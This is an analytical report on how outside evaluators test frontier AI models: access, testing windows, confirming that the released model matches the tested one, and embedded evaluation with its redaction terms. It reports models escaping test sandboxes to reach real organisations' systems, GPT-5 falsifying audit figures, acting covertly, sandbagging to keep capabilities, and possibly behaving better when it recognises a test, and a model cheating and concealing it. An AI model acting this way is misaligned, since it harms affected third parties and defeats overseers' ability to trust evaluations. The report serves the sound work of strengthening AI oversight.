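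The evidence is weaker for private agreements, since most contracts are confidential. Section 3(c) concerns mandatory requirements, so it would not obviously stop a developer from promising to wait. But METR's account of its GPT-5.6 Sol work, the CAISI announcement and the Forum's guidance all describe arrangements in which the developer decides about release. The Forum treats outside assessments as a way to complement the developer's internal safety process rather than replace it.

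A developer may still postpone a launch because of a bad result from outside testing, and the Forum expects assessments to inform such decisions. But the result is not a contractual condition of release, because the evaluator has no right to insist on a delay.

The order also gives developers little protection, because under its general provisions it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If a government tester leaked a model's secrets, the developer could not sue under the order and would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

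### Access to the model, information and time

Evaluation reports use "access" for very different arrangements. Charnock and colleagues classify access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have.

Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning. By METR's description, its access to GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives evaluators the model's internal signals (activations) and its gradients, which show how its output would change if its weights changed.

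The second dimension is information about the training data, deployment, internal test results and safety measures. At the low end, the developer might answer yes or no when asked whether its tests contradict the evaluator's. At the high end, it would hand over full reports and transcripts. Three proposed levels combine the dimensions, and each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Window | When it might suit |
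|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training, several checkpoints and visible reasoning | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Adds detailed test methods and the settings used to run the model | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities |
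| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Adds the detailed make-up of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The levels are meant to match the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. The Code asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. This can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues assign one level to each. On their reading, signatories should also share the model's specification, system prompt, training data and past results where these suit the risk and the test. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the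 Code is open to interpretation and that companies may give more access than is publicly known.

Actual testing windows have often been far shorter. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the British AISI, had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than even the lowest proposed level calls for. Charnock and colleagues had found no developer that gave more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

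More of one dimension can partly make up for less of another. For instance, an evaluator who can see the probability of each word needs fewer runs to get a statistically reliable result. But a full description of the training data won't reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) that can be found only by examining the model's internals. Extra information is also of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read it.

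### How a late checkpoint shortens the test

The testing window is especially vulnerable to being shortened because the developer controls both its start and end dates. Suppose a developer plans to launch on Thursday 20 May 2027 and to give a US evaluator 20 business days, including two at the start to check that the test environment is secure. Training then overruns, and the checkpoint arrives 12 business days late.

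| Step | Planned dates | Dates with a late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delivers the checkpoint | 5 April | 21 April |
| Evaluator checks the test environment | 5–6 April | 21–22 April |
| Evaluator runs the tests | 7–30 April (18 business days) | 23–30 April (6 business days) |
| Evaluator writes the draft | 3–7 May | 3–7 May |
| Developer comments | 10–14 May | 10–14 May |
| Evaluator finalises the report | 17–19 May | 17–19 May |
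| Developer releases the model | 20 May | 20 May |

The developer's delay cuts the evaluator's testing time by two thirds, from 18 days to six. Charnock and colleagues warn that in windows of three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and often find only obvious vulnerabilities. A finding that the model seems safe is therefore weaker evidence after six days of testing than after 18, and readers may not know how long the testing lasted unless the report gives the dates.

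The parties could recover some testing time by shortening the later steps. If the evaluator wrote its draft in three days, the developer commented in two and the evaluator finished in one, testing could run until 11 May and last 13 days. But the developer would then receive the draft at the end of 14 May, with three business days left before launch instead of eight, which is very little time to fix a serious problem.

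The alternative is to delay the launch by 12 business days, to 8 June, which would preserve the whole schedule. A contract could require this by counting the window forward from delivery and barring release until it ends. This would guarantee the evaluator time without giving it a veto over the model. The executive order instead places its window before the developer's planned release, so the window can shrink if the model is late. The Code's 20 business days come closer to a guarantee, because a signatory with a late checkpoint would have to postpone the launch or justify a shorter test.

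*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A developer that expects a late checkpoint could send the documents and an earlier version in advance so that the evaluator can prepare its tools. The evaluator would still have to run its tests on a version close to the final one.

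### Security risks for the developer

A developer has reasons besides its launch date to limit outside access. Word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and white-box access could in principle help someone reconstruct part of its weights. An evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks, for example by keeping the weights on their own servers and offering even some of the deeper tools through an API. Providing access would then mostly take staff time.

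Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks into seven categories: model theft, reconstruction of the model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate the severity of each risk under six types of access. They also propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, an evaluator might receive only the access its test needs, and only for a fixed period.

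The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from the developers, and the paper describes them as indicative. Google supported the project. The paper excludes access by government regulators, so it doesn't settle what a developer should demand from regulators. For the longer term, it proposes common definitions of access, shared security standards, and regular revision as threats change. The Frontier Model Forum's list of future work overlaps with these proposals but adds accreditation for evaluators and a stable way to fund them.

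### The incidents of mid-2026

Most of those categories concern outsiders obtaining or altering a model, but in 2026 developers also had to deal with models that caused harm during outside testing. In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The runs involved environments from Irregular, a cyber evaluation company. A misunderstanding between the two companies left these environments connected to the internet when they should have been cut off. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the fault went unnoticed for about three months.

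OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar incident involving its own models in Irregular's environment, and a separate one at the British AISI. The AISI testers had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test realistic, and models from OpenAI and another developer acted outside the authorised range. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its Claude Mythos 5 was one of these models. In both sets of tests, the models ran with some or all of their usual cyber safeguards switched off so that the evaluators could measure their capabilities.

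The parties were slow to tell each other about the incidents. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. AISI detected the activity in its own tests on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but told OpenAI only on 3 August. A contract can set a deadline for such notices. OpenAI said it would review its notification process, how it agrees the scope of a test, and when a test must stop. Neither company's account covers who pays for damage to the affected organisations.

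Anthropic also suspended external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It has not said exactly when they restarted, but it announced the resumption on 31 August, so the suspension lasted at most about five and a half weeks. Reuters and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) both reported the pause, relying on the company's own statement. A suspension of that length could use up a whole 20-day window. Anthropic had a good reason to stop, since models were reaching real systems and nobody had noticed. But a developer that wanted to avoid an awkward test could also cite security, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

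Before restarting, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. Tests should run by default in an isolated environment with no internet access, and testers should confirm the isolation before each evaluation. Before a run, they should also have the model try to escape under close supervision and check that the task can be solved, because agents given impossible tasks often look for other ways to succeed. Prompts should state what the model may and may not touch. A monitor should watch each run, end it if the model goes out of bounds, and alert a person. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator decide together whether they can detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

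These requirements make the security step longer and more demanding. Anthropic says partners should ideally test the environment at length before they begin, which takes the same staff time whether the window lasts six days or 20. An evaluator with a short window may have to choose between thorough checks and more tests, unless it can check the environment before the window opens.

Suspending outside tests for long would also make it harder to find problems that a developer's own audits miss. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of such severe misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends). The problem came to light in evaluations that Anthropic ran with an outside partner. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured task with no legitimate solution.

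## How can a tester know that the tested model is the one released?

An evaluator's findings about a checkpoint support claims about the released model only if the two are the same or differ in known ways. Training often continues during testing, so an evaluator that starts early may test a version that is never released.

Checking that the weights match is not enough, because customers use a whole system. Its behaviour also depends on the system prompt (standing instructions added to each conversation), filters that block some requests, and settings such as how long the model reasons. In one test from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 had to report measurements to an auditor, and honest figures could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. With the same weights, the model reported a false value in 3% of runs when the system prompt gave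 it a mildly worded goal, and in 21% when the wording was strong.

Changes to the weights can matter even more. Apollo also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which had reduced safety training. It took covert actions in an average of 28% of runs across 24 test environments, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary version.

Developers also release one model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser limits in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos. Because the difference is known, some of the results also apply to Fable. If Mythos can't help with a dangerous task, Fable almost certainly can't either, since extra filters only remove abilities. But testing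 how often Mythos refuses harmless biology questions would reveal little about Fable, whose filters block more of them.

A public interface may even send a request to a different model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. An outsider who tested Opus 5.5's hacking ability through an ordinary account would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

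### Two mismatches

In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI gave the team several early versions but not the final one, and did not let it fine-tune the model (train it further on its own data). The released GPT-4 could work with longer texts and solve problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI said the team would have to repeat the work on the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the released model's risky capabilities. METR later wrote that the work should not be considered an audit. The team had no right to disclose its findings outside the company, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect the release.

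The mismatch mattered because the testers had mostly found things GPT-4 could not do, and such findings may stop being true as the developer improves the model. If they had found that an early version could do something dangerous, the final version could probably have done it too, unless OpenAI had added a safeguard against it.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place rank on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta released the weights of a different version. Meta's announcement had labelled the ranked model as an experimental chat version, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. LMArena then tightened its rules, and the released version ranked about 32nd.

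Meta gained from entering a stronger version than the one it released, but a developer facing a safety test has an incentive to submit a weaker or better-behaved model. Outsiders could check Maverick easily because Meta had published its weights. They can as easily check models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, for the same reason. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of these models, all done without the companies' involvement. When a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders have to rely on its word or a technical check.

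### Written assurances

A contract can require the developer to state in writing that the tested and released models are the same, or to list the differences. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

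The public can't fully judge the assurances. Lucas Sato of METR said that METR had redacted some details of the checklist and its specific wording from the public report, but that no redaction changed the conclusions or tone. He also told a reader that METR had tested gpt-5-thinking, one of several models under the GPT-5 name, and agreed that the report should have specified this. OpenAI's system card was clearer about this.

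METR kept the practice in a different form for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR updated answers about key claims from the questionnaire used in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, but METR did not publish the answers with its findings. METR also relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI when it concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI therefore supplied both the model and part of the evidence about its abilities.

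In September, METR (2026) ran its own tests of Claude Opus 5.5 through API access over 10 business days. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The second answer depends on what happened inside the company, so even proof that METR had the released weights would not settle it. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic complied with any threshold in its own policies, or to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

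The value of a developer's assurance depends on the penalty for breaking it. In contract law, a false statement can support a claim for damages, but an unpaid evaluator such as METR would have lost little money. The public might also have been misled, but it is not a party to the contract. A developer that lies therefore mainly risks its reputation, and only if the lie is discovered.

Drafters can still make the assurance harder to evade by having it name a particular checkpoint and carry a date. A truthful statement made three weeks before launch doesn't cover any training that follows. Buyers of companies face the same problem, because a business can change between signing and completion. They commonly require the seller's statements to be true on both dates, and can back out of the purchase if they aren't. An evaluation agreement could likewise require the developer to repeat its assurance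 on release day. If the developer declined, the evaluator could announce that its findings don't apply to the released model, provided the contract didn't let the developer block the announcement.

### Changes after the test

Developers also update models after release, so a contract needs a duty to notify the evaluator and a rule about when to test again. Contracts usually require both after a "material" change, but this lets the developer decide what is material, and it has an incentive to decide that a change is not. A stricter rule would require notice after any change to the weights, system prompt or safety filters. Giving notice takes little effort, and it is much easier to prove that a change occurred than that it was important.

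Requiring a full retest after every change would take too much time. If a developer makes 12 changes in a year and a full test takes 20 business days, retesting would take 240 days, nearly the whole working year. The evaluator could instead spend one day on a short set of tests after each change, and repeat the full test only if the scores moved by more than an agreed amount. If that happened twice, the total would be 52 days. The short tests could miss a change in an ability they don't cover, so the evaluator should also be able to demand a few full tests without giving a reason.

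Existing commitments are looser. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to updating their safety report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for instance through further training or new tools. They owe this to the EU's AI Office, not to the outside evaluator. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it promised to publish a further review if the updated public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. That promise covered changes to the report, which METR could see for itself, not changes to the model.

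Developers often compare a new model with an earlier one so that they don't have to assess it from scratch. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged the model to be below the company's threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos below the threshold. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the evidence it received also included similarity to previous generations.

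The argument is reasonable if the tests cover the abilities that matter, but any error in the original judgement carries over. Anthropic had described its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 as somewhat uncertain. Small differences can also add up over several releases, so each new model should be compared with the last one that evaluators tested fully.

### Technical checks

Computer scientists have proposed several ways to replace part of the developer's word with evidence. Each needs cooperation from different parties.

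| Method | Who has to cooperate | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | The developer | Two weights files are identical | Whether the developer is running that file; prompts, filters and rerouting |
| Trusted execution environment | The developer, the evaluator and a hardware maker | An answer came from the same weights that earned a given test score | Whether the test was any good; whether the hardware is secure |
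| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer | An answer came from weights that the developer fixed in advance | Which weights produce the answers that come without a proof |
| Statistical comparison | Nobody, if the evaluator can query both versions | Two interfaces give different answers | Why they differ; rare behaviours |

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash of the weights file. The developer computes it at the start of testing, gives it to the evaluator, and computes it again for the released file. Matching hashes show that the two copies are identical. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a one-terabyte file takes only about 17 minutes. Software distributors have used this method for decades.

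An evaluator who works through an API never sees the file and has only the developer's word that the hash belongs to the model behind the API. A hash is still worth putting in a contract because it makes the assurance precise. An inspector with access to the developer's servers could later show that the released model has a different hash, whereas a promise to release "substantially the same model" leaves room for argument. The contract should also state which conversions it allows, because compressing the weights to run the model more cheaply changes the hash even if the answers barely change.

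### Testing inside protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect the hash to the model that is actually running. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. To prove this, the chip signs a measurement of the loaded program with a secret key that nobody can extract, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The procedure has four steps.

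1. The protected environment starts from a published program, creates an encryption key, and attests to both.
2. The developer checks the attestation, then encrypts the weights so that only this environment can open them. The auditor does the same with the test questions and code.
3. The environment hashes the weights and the test, runs the test, and releases a single overall score. A signed statement links the score to the hashes and goes into a public log.
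4. After release, the developer loads the model into a protected environment again. The environment stops if the model's hash doesn't match the log. Each answer to a user then comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its score.

This removes one problem of who goes first, because the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. The last step is the most demanding for the developer, which must also serve the released model from protected hardware. If it used that hardware only for the test, the auditor could tell from the log which weights earned the score, but not which weights the public API was using.

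The prototype ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Amazon's protected processors at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, but this matches the cost of running the model on an ordinary processor without protection. Protection roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining increase came from using a general-purpose processor.

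The slowdown would rule out some evaluations. METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had a limit of two million tokens, which the prototype would take more than 12 days to generate and the graphics chip less than three hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version on graphics chips with built-in protection could cost as little as five times the normal price, but at the time those chips could not protect a model spread over several of them, as the largest models are. The hardware is commercially available, but the audit procedure remains a research prototype.

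To fit the model into protected memory, the researchers also had to compress it. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the questions on a standard knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Part of the gap arose because the two versions could take in different amounts of text. The procedure can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but it can't prove that the two behave alike, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

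Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, which in this case was Amazon. Researchers have broken protections of this kind before. Running the test on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights.

### Proofs and statistical comparisons

With a zero-knowledge proof, the evaluator does not have to rely on a hardware maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. When the evaluator sends a prompt, the developer runs the model and produces a proof that the answer follows from the prompt and the committed weights. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the proofs from testing and from after release are valid for the same commitment, the answers in both periods came from the same model.

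Each proof covers only the answer it comes with. A developer could send proven answers to the evaluator and serve a different model to everyone else, unless ordinary customers could also demand proofs at random. The proof also does not cover filters outside the proven calculation.

Computing time is the larger obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind as orders of magnitude slower. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), who built a faster one called zkLLM, reported proofs in under 15 minutes for models with 13 billion parameters. The Attestable Audits prototype ran 1,500 prompts across three benchmarks. Proving them all at 15 minutes each would take one machine about 16 days. The largest current models are far bigger, and for them the method is still at the research stage.

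Statistical comparison is the only one of these checks that an outsider can do without the developer's help. The evaluator sends the same prompts many times to the tested version and the released one, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than they would by chance. If the agreement lets the evaluator keep the answers from the testing period, it doesn't need continued access to the tested version.

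The main cost is the price of the queries. Suppose the tested version answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and the released version 60%. The evaluator needs about 350 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Using many different prompts reduces the number of answers needed for each prompt. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports a method that typically detected altered models about 77% of the time, with an average of 10 answers per prompt. Of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. The method is therefore usable now, at least for open models with a public reference copy.

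A difference in behaviour between the tested and released models could come from a new system prompt, a filter or the type of account, so it doesn't show that the developer swapped the weights. For Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic stops API users from editing Claude's earlier context only if their accounts were created on or after 31 August 2026, so two evaluators with accounts of different ages could be using different interfaces to the same model. Finding no difference is also weak evidence about rare behaviour, because a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations will look the same as one that never does.

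### When the model recognises the test

Even if the tested and released models are identical, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, Apollo Research used another OpenAI model, o3, to check GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it recognised a test. In 48% of samples GPT-5 reasoned about how the task would be graded, and in 14% it reasoned that the test was about alignment, honesty or ethics.

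It is less clear whether recognising a test changed GPT-5's behaviour. Apollo first found that the model took fewer covert actions when it recognised an alignment test, which suggested that it was behaving well because it was being watched. After improving its grading, Apollo traced the pattern to differences between the test environments. Most individual environments showed no significant link, and in one the model was more likely to act covertly when it recognised the test. Apollo no longer considers the overall pattern clear evidence that GPT-5 adjusts its behaviour, but it can't rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in use. Apollo's measurements would also miss any recognition that GPT-5 did not express in its written reasoning.

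Identity checks can't detect whether a model is deliberately underperforming either. Apollo saw GPT-5 do this in some tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a longer-term goal. METR used automated review of GPT-5's reasoning to look for this behaviour and judged it unlikely in its own evaluation. That judgement depends on whether the reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing, and METR needs to know how the developer trained the model to assess that.

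In 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial situational awareness, including reasoning about the test environment, but gave no rate. The model cheated and tried to conceal misbehaviour fairly overtly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer problems, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

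## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

Embedded evaluation is an attempt to give evaluators deeper access. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually at its offices and on its equipment, and can consult internal records and staff. The evaluator can therefore study how the company trained a model and how employees use it before release, neither of which an outsider can see through an API.

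The developer performs first and gives up more than in an ordinary test. It can cut off access to an API, but it can't take back what visiting evaluators learn about how its training works. It therefore limits who comes in, what they can see and what they may publish afterwards. The evaluator's main risk comes at the end, when it may be unable to show readers the evidence for its conclusions.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI under strict terms of this kind. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak with some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad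 summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### From pledges to negotiations

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". None of these phrases establishes who decides which facts are secret, so an evaluator could control the conclusions of its report but be unable to publish the evidence for them.

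*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum dated 18 September, launched with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. A company would have a limited time to redact a report, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. The letter also asks companies to embed several evaluators, let them publish their disagreements, and not retaliate against them for unflattering findings.

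The companies' opening position was much further from this than their pledges suggested. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people who described the private talks to Reuters. The companies feared that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the people said the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and banning evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered whole organisations, it would be a burden in a field with few experienced evaluators. METR, for example, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it covered only individuals, METR could comply by sending separate teams.

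Neither company flatly denied the account. Anthropic said it did not accurately characterise all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. That is looser than its June arrangement with METR, which gave OpenAI a right of approval over the report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

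By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and access limits. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. The public promises may have strengthened the evaluators' position, since a company that had praised editorial independence in September would have looked bad announcing an approval right over METR in October.

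### The terms compared

Anthropic and OpenAI have described their arrangements in announcements, which are less precise than contracts. Reuters describes Anthropic's three tiers of access in detail. The terms at OpenAI come from its 16 November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and from the evaluators' accounts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most specific of these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI and Apollo Research at length.

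| Agreement | What the evaluator can reach | What stays out of reach | Time and payment | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for one narrow investigation | Unclear, but access is more limited than METR's | Unclear | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | Unclear | Unclear | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
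| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams; staff may share information | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | End date unclear; METR takes no fee | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people with selected models, checkpoints, code, data and training results; staff whom OpenAI authorises | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; material OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | Four months; payment unclear | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
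| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Other training runs, in the first phase | Length unclear; METR takes no fee | OpenAI may redact confidential information; it says evaluators can disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Anything more, unless OpenAI grants a request | Six weeks from early December; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models; it can say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
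| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Unclear | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. In November, METR and OpenAI agreed only preliminarily to another assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

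Anthropic's tiers are a form of tranche, because an evaluator that does well with a little access may receive more. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it reached the top tier. Starting with limited access lets Anthropic see how an evaluator handles confidential information before sharing more. But a newcomer's first report, which Anthropic has to approve, is also its application for more access, so the evaluator has a reason to be agreeable when it has the least freedom to publish.

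OpenAI has instead divided access by subject. Apollo looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers, Transluce reviews OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and METR studies one large training run. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will monitor and debug training runs. Its work is harder to call independent evaluation because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

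Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Publication gives OpenAI some reason to approve requests but doesn't force it to reveal the material. Transluce can also appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

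### What a redaction right can remove

A developer with an approval right can stop an entire report. A redaction right is weaker, because it lets the developer remove facts but not block the conclusions. How much weaker depends on which facts the developer may remove and whether the evaluator may tell readers that something was removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can remove under a broad redaction right. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on redacted information. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not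 discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR's assessment was substantial, but readers could not check it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent over eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could share more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The public learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but learned little about why METR believed this.

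Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument about training methods, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect both the public and the company's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell which reason came first. METR's right to describe the redactions helps, since readers at least know that an evaluator saw the evidence and which conclusions rest on it.

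McCandlish also said that the review began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so it doesn't show how the third-tier terms will work. Those terms appear to allow narrower redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes limited redactions covering areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. These closely match what METR can't see anyway. If the list is complete, Anthropic could redact little except what METR had come across by accident, and it isn't clear that it could have removed evidence about what drives its progress. If "areas such as" also covers training methods and computing capacity, a similar report could lose much the same evidence.

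Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information from the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee receives the complete version, so a body with authority over the company can check whether a redaction hides a serious problem. This doesn't replace public scrutiny, but it is especially useful for internal-only models, on which Transluce can't publish any results. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its users inside OpenAI, it would report this to the committee but not to the public.

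### When the evidence is a conversation

Employees often know about problems that don't appear in any document. Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored warnings from a monitoring system for a week. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest that this happened, or look for the warnings in records it can access. If OpenAI declined and Apollo could not access the relevant records, Apollo could not publish the engineer's account. It could say that OpenAI had declined to attest to it, and explain how that limited its conclusions.

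There is a case for such a rule. Employees can misremember or know only part of what happened, and OpenAI could hardly let its staff speak freely if any remark might appear in a public report. An attestation is also better evidence than an employee's remark, because the company stands behind it and has more to lose if it is false.

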